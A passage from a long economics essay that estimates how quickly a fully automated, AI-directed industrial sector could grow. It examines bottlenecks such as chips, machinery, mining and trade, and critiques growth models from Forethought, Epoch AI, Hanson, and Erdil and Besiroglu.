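Both the self-reproduction rate and the two-part model assume that the sector can make every input in the required amount. A single missing input can invalidate the result, even if that input is a small part of total cost.

Suppose every dollar of new capital contains five cents of advanced chips that only outside factories can make, and those factories can sell the sector chips worth 1 per cent of outside output each year. The sector can then add capital worth at most 20 per cent of outside output a year, a limit it reaches after about nine months. From that point it grows by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling, and its capital matches the outside economy's after 15 years instead of 4.5. If the chip supply doubles every two years, the sector catches up after 5.3 years, but in the long run it can double no faster than the chip supply.

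Chips are a plausible candidate for this role. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argued that advanced chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year, perhaps only after several doublings, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times, but acknowledged that the input-output data might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry.

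A low cost share helps if money is the constraint, because the sector can pay several times the normal price with little effect on its budget. It helps much less if nobody can build chip factories faster. New memory plants are arriving slowly, which supports this worry, but human crews are building them, and Binder's calculation assumes automated construction.

Human labour could be another missing input. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because automation would free everyone else to do the remaining task. That is more than four doublings, enough for a sector to grow far beyond the self-supply threshold. The argument works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but less well for a task that requires ten years of training, because the number of qualified people would limit production.

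The threshold should therefore come with a list of the inputs the sector still buys and an estimate of how fast outside producers could expand the supply of each. A sector that makes 95 per cent of its capital by value may be no closer to independence than one that makes 60 per cent, if neither can make the same essential chips.

### Payments, wear and kinds of goods

The two-part model also leaves out the sector's trade with customers and payments to owners. Selling steel to buy turbines of equal value doesn't change the sector's total capital in the model, though it may help a young sector that can make steel but not turbines. Paying dividends and interest slows the sector's growth. If a quarter of its output goes to outside investors, growth from reinvestment falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and the sector's capital matches the outside economy's after 5.4 years instead of 4.5. Falling export prices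 would also slow growth whenever the sector relied on sales to pay for inputs.

Diverting 13 per cent of output would shrink the rest of the economy, but the model omits this effect by holding Y constant. If all the equipment and structures that people now build went to the AI-directed sector, nobody would replace what wears out elsewhere. With wear of 5 per cent a year, and output falling in step with capital, the outside economy would be about a fifth smaller after four and a half years. This would delay the sector in reaching its target size by only about a month, since it would by then make most of its own capital. The more likely obstacle is political, because households would notice their living standards falling well before the sector had much to offer them.

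Finally, the model adds all capital together, so a dollar of warehouses counts the same as a dollar of machine tools. But the self-reproduction rate applies only to a sector with the right mix of industries. In the fastest-growing mix that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates, machinery is 17 per cent of output, compared with about 1 per cent in the US economy. Investors could therefore have plenty of money and still find too few machines to buy. Only a model with many separate industries can measure the resulting delay.

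## Tracing the change industry by industry

An AI-directed sector needs so much machinery, metal and construction to build its own factories that its share of world output understates its size in the markets that matter most to its growth. A sector that produces only 6 per cent as much as the outside economy could already need as much machinery as the outside economy makes.

An estimate by industry takes four steps.

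1. Compare each industry's share of the sector's output with its share of the outside economy's output.
2. Work out how large the sector can become before it needs as much of each product as the outside economy makes.
3. Estimate how long existing industries would take to expand in the right proportions.
4. Correct for imports, which speed up the expansion, and for poorer mines, which slow it down.

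### Which industries have to grow most

*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the current mix of US industries with the mix that could grow fastest in a fully automated economy. The last two columns of the table apply those figures to a sector that has the fastest-growing mix, starts at one per cent of the outside economy's output and doubles every year. Both columns assume that the outside economy has the US mix of industries.

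| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix | Sector's overall size when it matches the outside industry | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 6% | 2.7 |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 9% | 3.2 |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 16% | 4.0 |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 17% | 4.1 |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 24% | 4.6 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 29% | 4.9 |
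| All industries | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.6 |

These six industries produce about a tenth of US output today but would produce more than three-fifths in the fastest-growing mix. Robot factories and data centres, which barely exist in the 2017 figures, would add only another 2 per cent.

The sector matches the outside economy in machinery almost four years before it does so overall, and it would start to move machinery prices even earlier. At one per cent of the outside economy's size, a sector that made no machinery itself would have to buy 16 per cent of the machinery the outside economy makes. The threshold given earlier for a buyer that doubles every year was about 6 per cent of the market, at a combined elasticity of 0.5. Such a sector would reach that threshold at 0.4 per cent of the outside economy's size.

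The shares are in dollars at today's prices, and those prices would change as the mix changed. If machinery became half as expensive relative to everything else, its share of the fastest-growing mix would fall from 17 to 9 per cent, even with just as many machines in the economy. The ratio between the two shares is more reliable than either share alone, because it shows roughly how much an industry has to grow relative to the others.

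The US mix is also a poor guide to the world's. China makes more than half of the world's steel, and manufacturing is a larger share of the world economy than of the US economy. If machinery were 2.2 per cent of outside output instead of 1.1, the sector would match it one doubling later, after 3.7 years.

### A transition model with 71 industries

Binder has modelled how the US economy could move from its current mix of industries to the fastest-growing one, using the 2017 tables simplified to 71 industries. Unlike the two-part model, this one has no separate AI-directed sector. Its assumption is that robots and AI can replace every worker from the first day, and the whole economy then shifts towards the industries that help it grow.

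1. Each industry starts with its actual output and capital.
2. An industry can produce anything from nothing up to the most that its installed capital allows.
3. Part of the output covers the materials that industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital, today's household consumption and today's net exports.
4. A planner decides which industries receive the rest as new capital. Each industry needs its own combination of buildings, machinery and electronics, so spare cement can't make up for missing turbines.
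5. The new capital raises capacity, and the planner chooses again.

In symbols, the planner has to respect two limits at every moment:

x ≤ z

B × (yearly increase in z) ≤ x − Ax − Dz − C

Here x lists the output of each industry, and z lists the most that each could produce with its installed capital. C is consumption plus net exports, both held fixed. A, B and D are the same materials, capital and replacement requirements used to calculate the self-reproduction rate.

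The planner aims to end with as much capital as possible in the fastest-growing mix, but other goals would lead to nearly the same path. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, a planner with enough time should build up the fastest-growing mix first, even if the final aim is more electricity or more shoes, and switch to the final product only near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long journey saves time by detouring to a motorway.

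In a small example, an economy has one machine that makes machines, at a rate of one a year, and 20 machines that generate power. The planner wants to double power generation, which takes 20 new machines. If every new machine goes straight to the power industry, the doubling takes 20 years. If new machines make more machines for the first three years, the economy can then make 20 a year, so it builds the 20 power machines in the fourth year. Doubling power again takes 1.7 years, because the machine industry is now large.

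### How long the transition takes

The US results follow a similar pattern. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Construction takes longer, and utilities, which are mainly electricity, take the longest. Utilities are already a large industry, so the planner has less room to expand them by diverting goods from other uses, and they need about $7.60 of capital for each dollar of yearly output.

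Industries grow at such different rates that the economy has no single doubling date. Utilities are the best single measure, because every industry needs energy and no economy can grow far beyond its energy supply. The table gives the years from the start until utility output reaches two, four and eight times its original level.

| Case | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | Doubling time in the fastest-growing mix |
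|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and computing, plants run as today | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, plants run as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Robots and computing at cost, plants run round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

With plants run as they are today, the economy's first doubling takes 4.3 years. It would take 1.3 years if the economy already had the fastest-growing mix and reinvested everything, so starting with the wrong mix and keeping up consumption add three years. With plants run round the clock, they add 1.4 years. Most of this delay comes before the first doubling. By the third doubling, output is growing almost as fast as it would in the fastest-growing mix.

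The supply of robots does not limit the economy's growth. The model has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year. At $30,000 each, 20 million would cost $600 billion, a little over one per cent of the economy's initial stock of buildings and equipment, which is worth roughly $50 trillion.

#### Saving and construction time

In the figures above, new capital starts work as soon as industries have produced it, and the planner invests all output above today's level of consumption. This means investing over 60 per cent of output by the second year and nearly 90 per cent by the fourth. No country is likely to hold living standards constant for that long while its output multiplies.

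The next table relaxes both assumptions but keeps plants running round the clock. Each cell shows the number of years until utilities double, followed by the number of years until they double again. The savings rate is the largest share of output that the planner may invest, including replacing worn-out capital.

| Savings rate | No construction lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
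| No limit | 2.4, then 3.8 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.6, then 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

A 50 per cent savings rate with a half-year lag is a reasonable central case. The first doubling then takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Plants run as they are today would also take 4.3 years for the first doubling, but only with no lags and no limit on saving. A half-year construction lag would raise that to about six years if it added the same 1.7 years as it does for round-the-clock plants.

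Saving more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain, because by then the limit is how fast capital-goods industries can expand. The two-part model has no such limit, so it overstates the benefit of a high outside investment share.

Saving less has a larger effect, but utilities would still double in under six years if people consumed 80 per cent of output, close to the present US share, and there were no construction lags.

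The lags cover the time needed to build and install equipment, but not the time buyers spend waiting for their turn. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out the order backlogs for turbines and transformers because a backlog shows how many orders are ahead of a new buyer, while the growth rate of a self-sufficient economy depends on how long each turbine takes to make. This is the right choice for a sector that makes its own turbines, but one that still buys them has to join the queue. In mid-2026, the queue at GE Vernova already stretched to 2031, a longer wait than the central case allows for the whole first doubling.

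#### Reusing what already exists

In the model, converting old buildings and equipment to new uses brings the first doubling of utilities forward by only a few months, even when the planner can recover nearly all of their value, which is unrealistic. The model represents conversion, such as turning offices into factories or using steel from shopping centres in machine tools, by letting the planner demolish capital in one industry and use part of its value in another.

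Most existing capital produces things that people use, so the planner can't take it without lowering living standards. Much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Asking households to wait for new cars and appliances would free up little capacity, since durable goods are under 2 per cent of consumption.

#### When the clock starts

The dates count from when AI and robots can do every job at the assumed cost. The first doubling would be delayed because investors would need time to redirect their money and the first automated building crews would be slower than later ones. But companies would probably have built many robot factories and power plants before full automation arrived, so the economy would start closer to the right mix than it was in 2017. Binder's model includes neither the delays nor this head start, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

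### What happens when the model leaves out extra imports

The calculation of the self-reproduction rate assumes a closed US economy, with exports set to zero. The transition model keeps existing trade but holds net exports at today's level, so domestic industries have to supply all the additional machines, metal and power equipment.

A real country could import machine tools from Germany or Japan while its own machine industry was still small. Leaving out these imports makes the first doubling look slower than it would be. In the example with machines and power, if foreign suppliers sell the country one extra machine a year, its initial supply doubles, and power generation doubles after 3.3 years instead of four. With three extra machines a year, power generation doubles after 2.6 years.

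The extra imports have little effect after that. By the end of the first doubling, the country makes 19 machines a year and imports one, so imports are 5 per cent of its supply. The second doubling takes about 1.7 years whether or not the imports continue. Foreign suppliers could keep their original share only by expanding as fast as the country does.

Higher prices would also reduce the gain from imports. If the country starts with a quarter of the world's machine production, buying one extra machine for each one it makes would add 25 per cent to world demand. With the elasticities assumed earlier for an input in short supply, this would raise the price to about 1.7 times its old level.

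The size of the error therefore depends on who is growing.

| Who is growing | Can it import the goods it lacks? | Error from leaving out extra imports |
|---|---|---|
| A small country or a young sector | Yes, at nearly unchanged prices in most markets | Largest: imports could remove most of the delay caused by the wrong mix |
| The United States alone | Partly, at rising prices | Moderate, and mostly in the first doubling |
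| The whole world at once | No | None |

The world is a closed economy, so the assumption becomes accurate as the sector approaches world scale. It would also be accurate from the start if every major country tried to build an automated economy at the same time, since each would want to keep its machine tools. The dates are therefore somewhat late as a forecast of one country's early growth, but not as a forecast for the world.

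#### Imports that the tables treat as domestic goods

Holding trade fixed can also make growth look too fast. The input-output tables record what each industry uses, whether it comes from home or abroad. If an American server maker uses chips from Taiwan, the calculation assumes that American electronics factories can make any additional chips with their existing methods. But the most advanced chips need equipment and skills that the average electronics factory does not have. The error would last until somebody built the missing industry, even if the rest of the economy grew. Goods that are almost entirely imported therefore belong on the list of inputs the country cannot yet make.

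#### How small a self-sufficient sector could be

A young sector might try to avoid trade by making everything itself. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline* argues that a core of automated mines and factories could grow even if hospitals and housing did not change. Its growth would depend on raw materials, the speed of its machines, and the few things it still had to buy, such as semiconductors and rare earths.

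In the comments, a reader objects that almost every industry needs steel, concrete, copper wire and many other basic goods, and that a core that made all of these as cheaply as the rest of the world would have to be at least as big as a large country's economy. The author replies that the core would be very large, but much smaller than today's manufacturing industry, most of which serves consumers.

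The industry shares partly support the author, because the six industries that dominate the fastest-growing mix are only a tenth of the US economy. But input-output calculations can't show how small the core could be. In these calculations, a chip plant a thousandth of the normal size makes a thousandth of the chips at the same cost per chip. A real chip plant costs billions of dollars and works only at full scale, so a young sector would have to buy chips and many other goods from outside even if it had the right mix of industries.

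#### Gains from trade that would last

Trade also lets each economy make what it makes most efficiently, and that gain doesn't have to fade with size. To gauge how large the gain could be, Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the US economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as five islands, each with its own production methods. The islands can trade goods that have changed little over time, such as aluminium and electricity, but must supply their own construction and business services.

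The 2017 economy could grow at 0.88 a year by itself if AI shortened construction times and human workers didn't need offices and other facilities. If the islands trade only the goods that can be compared most reliably, the rate rises to 1.12, mainly because older methods used less machinery.

The gain comes from differences between production methods, and today's rich countries use similar ones, so adding their tables to the historical US tables made little further difference. Tables from developing countries might add more, because those countries use more labour and less capital, but Binder found none that were detailed enough. The evidence so far suggests that the main benefit of trade with today's rich economies would be a faster start.

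### Prices during the first doubling

The planner moves goods between industries directly, so the transition model has no market prices. In Binder's own forecast of the boom, however, investors would outbid other buyers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to restart idle factories and run underused ones for longer, and more people might work in factories during the boom.

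The forecast and the model are more compatible than they first appear. Running plants round the clock cuts the time to the first doubling of utilities from 4.3 years to 2.4, and high prices would persuade owners to do it. At the start there would be too few robots to staff the extra shifts, so people would have to work them. If factories couldn't find enough workers, the first doubling would take closer to 4.3 years.

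How much prices would rise depends on spare capacity. Extra orders worth one per cent of US output, at the original prices, would nearly double demand for machinery.

- If the elasticity of supply is 0.2 and the elasticity of other buyers' demand is 0.3, the price rises about sevenfold.
- If extra shifts raise the elasticity of supply to 1.7, the price rises by about 40 per cent.

Both elasticities of supply are illustrative. Imports would reduce the price rise in either case, because the orders would be a smaller share of the world market than of the American one. Even the smaller of the two rises is well above ten per cent, so the economy would cross the price threshold for machinery at the start of the transition.

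The model protects today's consumption in full, but in the forecast, investors take some resources that people would otherwise have consumed. Households would also pay more for cars and appliances that need the same parts as robots. Lower consumption would not speed up the buildout much, though, because little of what people buy is useful in a factory.

### Mining costs at world scale

A small sector that needs more copper can buy it from existing mines at close to the world price. Once the sector uses more copper than everyone else combined, it can't get enough by outbidding other buyers and has to open new mines with poorer ore. Trade can't relieve a worldwide shortage, so the cost of mining matters more as the sector grows.

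*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the effect by increasing the capital that mines and wells need per unit of output, then recalculating the self-reproduction rate. The figures are for plants that run round the clock and do not include construction delays.

| Capital needed per unit | All mining, oil and gas | Oil and gas only | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | Doubling time if all rise |
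|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 2 times | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 12 months |
| 5 times | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 17 months |
| 10 times | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 26 months |
| 20 times | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 50 months |

Binder argues that even large increases in mining costs would do little to slow growth, because mining is only about one per cent of output. The table supports this for metals but not for oil and gas. A fivefold cost increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the growth rate by only about 0.01, while the same increase for oil and gas lowers it by 0.2.

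#### Metals

Copper shows how to find a realistic multiple. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment means mining about as much copper as people have ever mined, roughly 800 million tonnes. Miners take the better ore first. As the copper content of the ore falls, they must process more rock for each tonne of metal, and the capital they need rises in proportion.

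| Size of the world economy | Copper content of the poorest ore in use | Capital per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.5% | 1 times |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

In rock that contains less than about 0.1 per cent copper, most of the copper is locked inside ordinary minerals, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before miners had to use such rock, high prices would encourage manufacturers to switch to aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium ore is plentiful. Producing iron, which matters most for machinery and buildings, would take only 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times today's size.

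With realistic multiples for each metal, poorer ore lowers the self-reproduction rate by only about 0.02. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for the metals it covers, because it allows no substitution. Rarer metals could still be a problem. A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, which presents the same calculation, estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Electronics makers would therefore have to find ways to use less gold.

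#### Oil and gas

An economy burns most of its oil instead of storing it in buildings and machines, so fuel runs short sooner than metal. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Doubling the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion, including the fuel burned during the buildout. Growing to five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, more than the amount that remains recoverable. Some companies already turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel commercially, but production would have to grow enormously to cover the shortfall.

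The world economy will be about twice its present size when the sector matches the outside economy, so the relevant row is the one for twice the capital. That row probably overstates the problem, because copper and gas would need less than twice as much capital by then. If outsiders invest 13 per cent of their output, the two-part model puts the match at 3.7 years. Using the lower rate of 0.70 from the start, to account for mining's greater capital needs, delays the match to 4.1 years.

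The effect grows with each later doubling. An economy that still relied mainly on oil would have to change its energy source before it reached five times today's size. Natural gas would last until about eight to ten times today's size, which is only about a year longer if the economy doubles every year.

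## Checking what other growth models assume about the outside economy

Forecasts of AI-driven growth often give a single growth rate or doubling time. A rate that suits a young sector trading with a large outside economy may be wrong once the sector makes up most of the world economy. Four questions help show which case a model describes.

1. Is there an outside economy? A model of one economy cannot show a sector growing by trade with a larger one.
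2. Are the outside economy's prices fixed? If they are, the model suits only a price-taker.
3. Can the outside economy run short of particular goods? If all capital is interchangeable, a shortage of turbines cannot slow growth.
4. Can one work out when outside help ends? Otherwise it is easy to extend an early growth rate too far.

Some models depend on an outside economy without mentioning it, for example by valuing robots' work at today's wages.

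### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems watch human workers through cameras and microphones and tell them how to work better. Workers become about twice as productive, better management triples the output of firms, and the manual workforce doubles as people leave office jobs. Together these changes raise physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories full of different machines can collectively make more of themselves. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build things. Smaller objects are faster to build, so the machines might double in number in days or weeks.

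The tenfold gain applies better to a single firm than to the whole world. A bricklayer who works twice as fast needs twice as many bricks. One firm can buy the extra bricks, but if every bricklayer speeds up, someone has to build more kilns to make them.

Forethought estimates the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. The first, described earlier, divides US manufacturing capital by yearly value added and gives 2.1 years. (Forethought's summary table swaps the numerator and denominator in this ratio and the one for robots.) Better management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, while slow construction would lengthen it slightly.

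The 2.1-year figure leaves out compounding. If new factories start producing as soon as they are finished, the doubling time is 2.1 × ln 2, or 1.4 years, even before any improvement in management. But manufacturing output also includes food and medicines, which can't be used as factory equipment. Their makers would have to sell them and buy machines with the money, so using the ratio assumes an outside economy that trades at today's prices.

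The second estimate compares a robot's earnings with its cost.

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000.
2. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 to make, so it earns back its cost in five months.
3. That cost assumes factories that pay for themselves over ten years. If the number of robots has to double in two years, new factories must pay for themselves in two, which makes each robot about five times as expensive.
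4. A robot earns $480,000 in two years, which roughly covers the higher cost. A two-year doubling is therefore feasible.
5. If half the cost of a robot is human thinking that AI could do almost for free, Forethought reduces the doubling time to about a year.

The last step reduces it too much. With T for the doubling time in years, steps 3 and 4 amount to

240,000 × T = 100,000 × 10 ÷ T

This gives T = 2.0. Halving the cost of a robot lowers T only to 1.4, because a factory that has to pay for itself sooner adds more to the cost of each robot. If robots became so common that their earnings fell by half, T would return to 2.0, unless cheap robot labour also made factories cheaper.

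Forethought expects existing factories and human workers to speed up the early doublings. New factories become essential only when demand for robots exceeds what existing factories can make. Forethought does not estimate when that happens. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far. If converted car and electronics factories could make roughly 10 million a year, the number of robots could double more than six times before anyone needed a new factory. Rapid early doublings would therefore be weak evidence that robots can build their own factories.

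Forethought guesses that shortages of raw materials will not hold growth back, because people have usually found substitutes or better ways to mine. It treats energy as the eventual limit. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. Forethought acknowledges that some other kind of capital might improve more slowly than robots and become a bottleneck.

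#### Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars

Forethought supports its estimate by noting that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. It gives no figures, but the claim is roughly right for their years of fast growth. Solar capacity, for instance, rose from about 40 GW in 2010 to about 700 GW in 2020, doubling every 2.4 years.

All three industries were small compared with the economy that supplied them. The 2026 forecast of just over a billion phones at $581 each comes to about $0.6 trillion, or half a per cent of world output, and the phone market has not grown quickly for years. People bought about 17 million electric cars in 2024, which at an assumed $40,000 each comes to a little over half a per cent of world output. None of the industries made most of its own equipment. They bought machines, glass and steel from other industries and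 hired people to build their factories.

These precedents are good evidence that an industry can double every two years while the outside economy supplies it, but not that it can double every year or sustain the two-year rate at world scale. An industry with sales equal to half a per cent of world output would have to keep doubling every two years for another 15 years to match the rest of the world.

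Even at this size, fast growth caused shortages. Solar manufacturers pushed up the price of purified silicon in the mid-2000s, and electric car makers did the same with lithium in 2021 and 2022. Both industries kept growing, which suggests that a small sector can survive a shortage of one input if outside suppliers eventually catch up.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes a model by the research organisation Epoch AI that links spending on AI to automation and growth. Investment buys more computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, which leaves more to invest.

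The model treats the world as one economy. It starts with world output of $110 trillion, $450 trillion of capital and 3.6 billion workers. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption, computing hardware, other capital and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The model has no trade, and the paper lists the lack of prices, wages and interest rates among the model's limitations.

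Investment slows down because adding capital quickly costs more. If K is the world's existing capital and i is the amount added in a year, the cost is

i + a × i² ÷ (2K)

where a is one year by default. The cost of the last unit added works much like a price.

| Capital added in a year, as a share of existing capital | Total cost, as a share of existing capital | Cost of the last unit compared with normal |
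|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005% | 1.01 times |
| 10% | 10.5% | 1.1 times |
| 30% | 34.5% | 1.3 times |
| 100% | 150% | 2 times |

This cost depends on how fast the whole world's capital grows, so it hardly affects a small sector. If a sector with one per cent of the world's capital doubles in a year, it raises the cost of the last unit by only about one per cent. But by the estimates given earlier, such a sector could be buying 16 per cent of the outside economy's machinery, enough to raise machinery prices sharply. The formula is more realistic for a sector that holds a large part of the world's capital.

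Anyone reproducing the model should use the formula rather than the paper's description of it. For a world that invests an amount equal to its entire capital stock in one year, the parameter list gives a loss of about 70 per cent, but the formula gives 27 per cent. The list may give the share kept instead of the share lost.

GATE uses a separate, steeper cost formula for computing hardware. With illustrative settings (an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year), doubling the world's computing hardware in a year makes the last unit four times as expensive and the average unit 2.3 times as expensive. GATE can therefore represent a general shortage of chips, but not a shortage of turbines or machine tools.

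Users can also add an input that never grows, such as land, but the default settings leave it out. At the strongest setting for this input, multiplying all other inputs by 100 raises output only 25-fold.

The model's planner invests far more in AI than real investors do. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, largely because AI could take over work for which people earn about $50 trillion a year. The $25 trillion is about three-quarters of expected world investment in 2026 and about 25 times actual AI investment. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast review of the model, reports that world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027 in the default scenario, compared with the IMF's forecast of 3.1 per cent for 2026.

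Epoch AI says that the predictions of its GATE model are not its own forecasts. The model's planner can assign half the world's factories to AI, whereas investors would have to outbid everyone else who wanted the factories' output. The early years of a GATE scenario are therefore a poor guide to what a young sector could buy.

### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds machine workers to a standard growth model. The model has one world economy with human workers, computers and other capital. Once computers are cheap enough, machines can fill human jobs, and their number can rise as fast as employers want. Hanson assumes that new capital is productive immediately and never wears out.

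When machines do all the jobs, growth settles at

(growth of general technology + m × rate at which computer prices fall) ÷ (1 − b − m)

Here m measures how strongly output responds to computers and machine workers, and b does the same for other capital. Hanson sets m = 0.27 and b = 0.5, and assumes that general technology grows one per cent a year and computer prices halve every two years. With these values, economic growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year before machine intelligence to 45 per cent afterwards.

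The computer price is the important assumption, because it falls on a fixed schedule however many computers people buy. Changing the schedule in the formula gives these results:

| Computer prices halve | Yearly growth with machine intelligence | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| every 2 years (Hanson's assumption) | 45% | 18 months |
| every 4 years | 25% | 2.8 years |
| never | 4.3% | 16 years |

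If computers stopped getting cheaper, growth would be no faster than before machine intelligence. The almost sixfold rise in memory prices shows that AI demand can interrupt the decline in computer prices, at least for a few years. Adding construction delays or wear to the model would matter less, because they would mainly lower the level of output and leave its long-run growth rate about the same.

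Hanson also considers a world where people pay extra for some services because a human provides them. If these jobs keep a constant weight of 0.05 in the economy, compared with 0.25 for all human labour before, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

In another version, technology improves and computers get cheaper as the world gains experience in making things. Growth then becomes extremely sensitive to automation. Lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating, so there is no steady rate. This sensitivity is a reason to distrust precise forecasts from this version.

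The model has no separate AI-directed sector, but Hanson estimates how quickly machines could take over jobs. Suppose people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. They reach half of all jobs during those four years, but that date cannot be used as the date of the majority threshold, because jobs may differ in how much they produce and machines may do them under human direction.

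### Inputs that are slow to accumulate

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews arguments for and against explosive growth, which it defines as world output growing by at least 30 per cent a year. One argument against it is that AI could multiply the number of workers, but land, energy and physical capital might grow too slowly to keep them busy.

Land and energy leave a lot of room for growth. By the paper's figures, people have built on about 1.5 per cent of the Earth's habitable land and use about a thousandth of the energy that arrives from the sun. Even with no gains in efficiency, output could grow about 100-fold. That would take 17.5 years at 30 per cent a year, and the sector would pass all three thresholds long before then.

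Physical capital is the more serious constraint, because factories take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu represent this with a model in which investment responds to saving only gradually. If c is the growth rate without delays and D is the average delay in years, the growth rate g solves

g × (1 + g × D) = c

With c = 0.6, close to the self-reproduction rate used earlier, the results are:

| Average delay | Growth rate | Doubling time |
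|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.42 | 1.6 years |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.26 | 2.7 years |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 3.5 years |

A growth rate of 0.26, compounded continuously, is 30 per cent a year, so an average delay of about five years would be needed to bring this economy below the threshold for explosive growth. In this model some investment arrives early and some late, but if every project took exactly five years, growth would fall further, to 0.21. Delays of that length are rare for a single factory, though a buyer who orders a gas turbine today can wait about as long.

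Erdil and Besiroglu cite China to show that capital can grow fast enough. China's output grew by about 10 per cent a year for a long time, and by about 15 per cent in its best years. The world would need only twice that peak rate, and would have AI to help. But China grew as part of a much larger world economy that sold it advanced machines and bought its exports. Trade doesn't fully explain its growth, since it made most of its own steel and cement. Still, its record is better evidence of how fast a young sector can grow than of how fast the whole world can.

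A separate calculation in the review treats AI systems as workers that a company can buy. If the computing for one AI worker costs $15,000, the economy can grow 30 per cent a year by saving about 20 per cent of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that heavy demand could raise the price of computing. By their formula, doubling the cost raises the saving needed for that growth to 32 per cent of output, and tripling it raises the figure to 43 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

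Tasks that only people can do may be another slow input. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that such "weak links" restrain growth even when machines improve rapidly. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if a tenth of tasks stay human, output could still plausibly rise 100-fold. If a quarter do, and other tasks are poor substitutes for them, the increase is only eightfold. This limit would barely affect a small sector, which could hire people from the rest of the economy to do its human tasks, but a sector at world scale would have nobody left to hire.

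Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that slow-to-accumulate inputs prevent explosive growth at between 10 and 33 per cent. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. An economy could fall short of their 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth and still double every three years.

### Comparing the models

The table also includes Binder's three calculations.

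| Model | Is there an outside economy? | Are its prices fixed? | Can it run short of particular goods? | Can one work out when outside help ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, factory estimate | Implied | Yes | No | No |
| Forethought, robot estimate | Implied | Yes, including wages | No, though new factories cost extra | Only with a figure for how many robots existing factories can make |
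| GATE | No | It has no prices, but fast investment costs more | Only computing hardware and an optional fixed input | No |
| Hanson | No | Computer prices fall on a fixed schedule | No | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | No | Yes, for computing | Discussed, but not in the calculations | No |
| Binder, self-reproduction rate | No | Yes, at 2017 levels | No | No |
| Binder, two-part model | Yes | It has no prices, so in effect yes | No | Yes |
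| Binder, 71 industries | Only as a fixed amount of trade | It has no prices | Yes | No |

None of these models can locate a price threshold, because that requires the elasticities of a particular market. The 71-industry model comes closest, since it shows which industries are likely to run short first. Only the two-part model can date the self-supply threshold, and it can also date the majority threshold for the sector itself. The one-economy models give a growth rate for the world but cannot separate the sector's output from everyone else's.

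The fast growth rates in these models could still be right. Trammell and Korinek's review finds that fully automating production would alone greatly raise growth. A one-economy model can describe a fully automated economy well but still be misleading about how a small sector reaches that point.

| Model | Adjustment while the sector is small | Adjustment once it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Use two years per doubling as the historical benchmark, and faster only with strong outside investment | Use the self-reproduction rate of a complete economy, and let robots' earnings fall |
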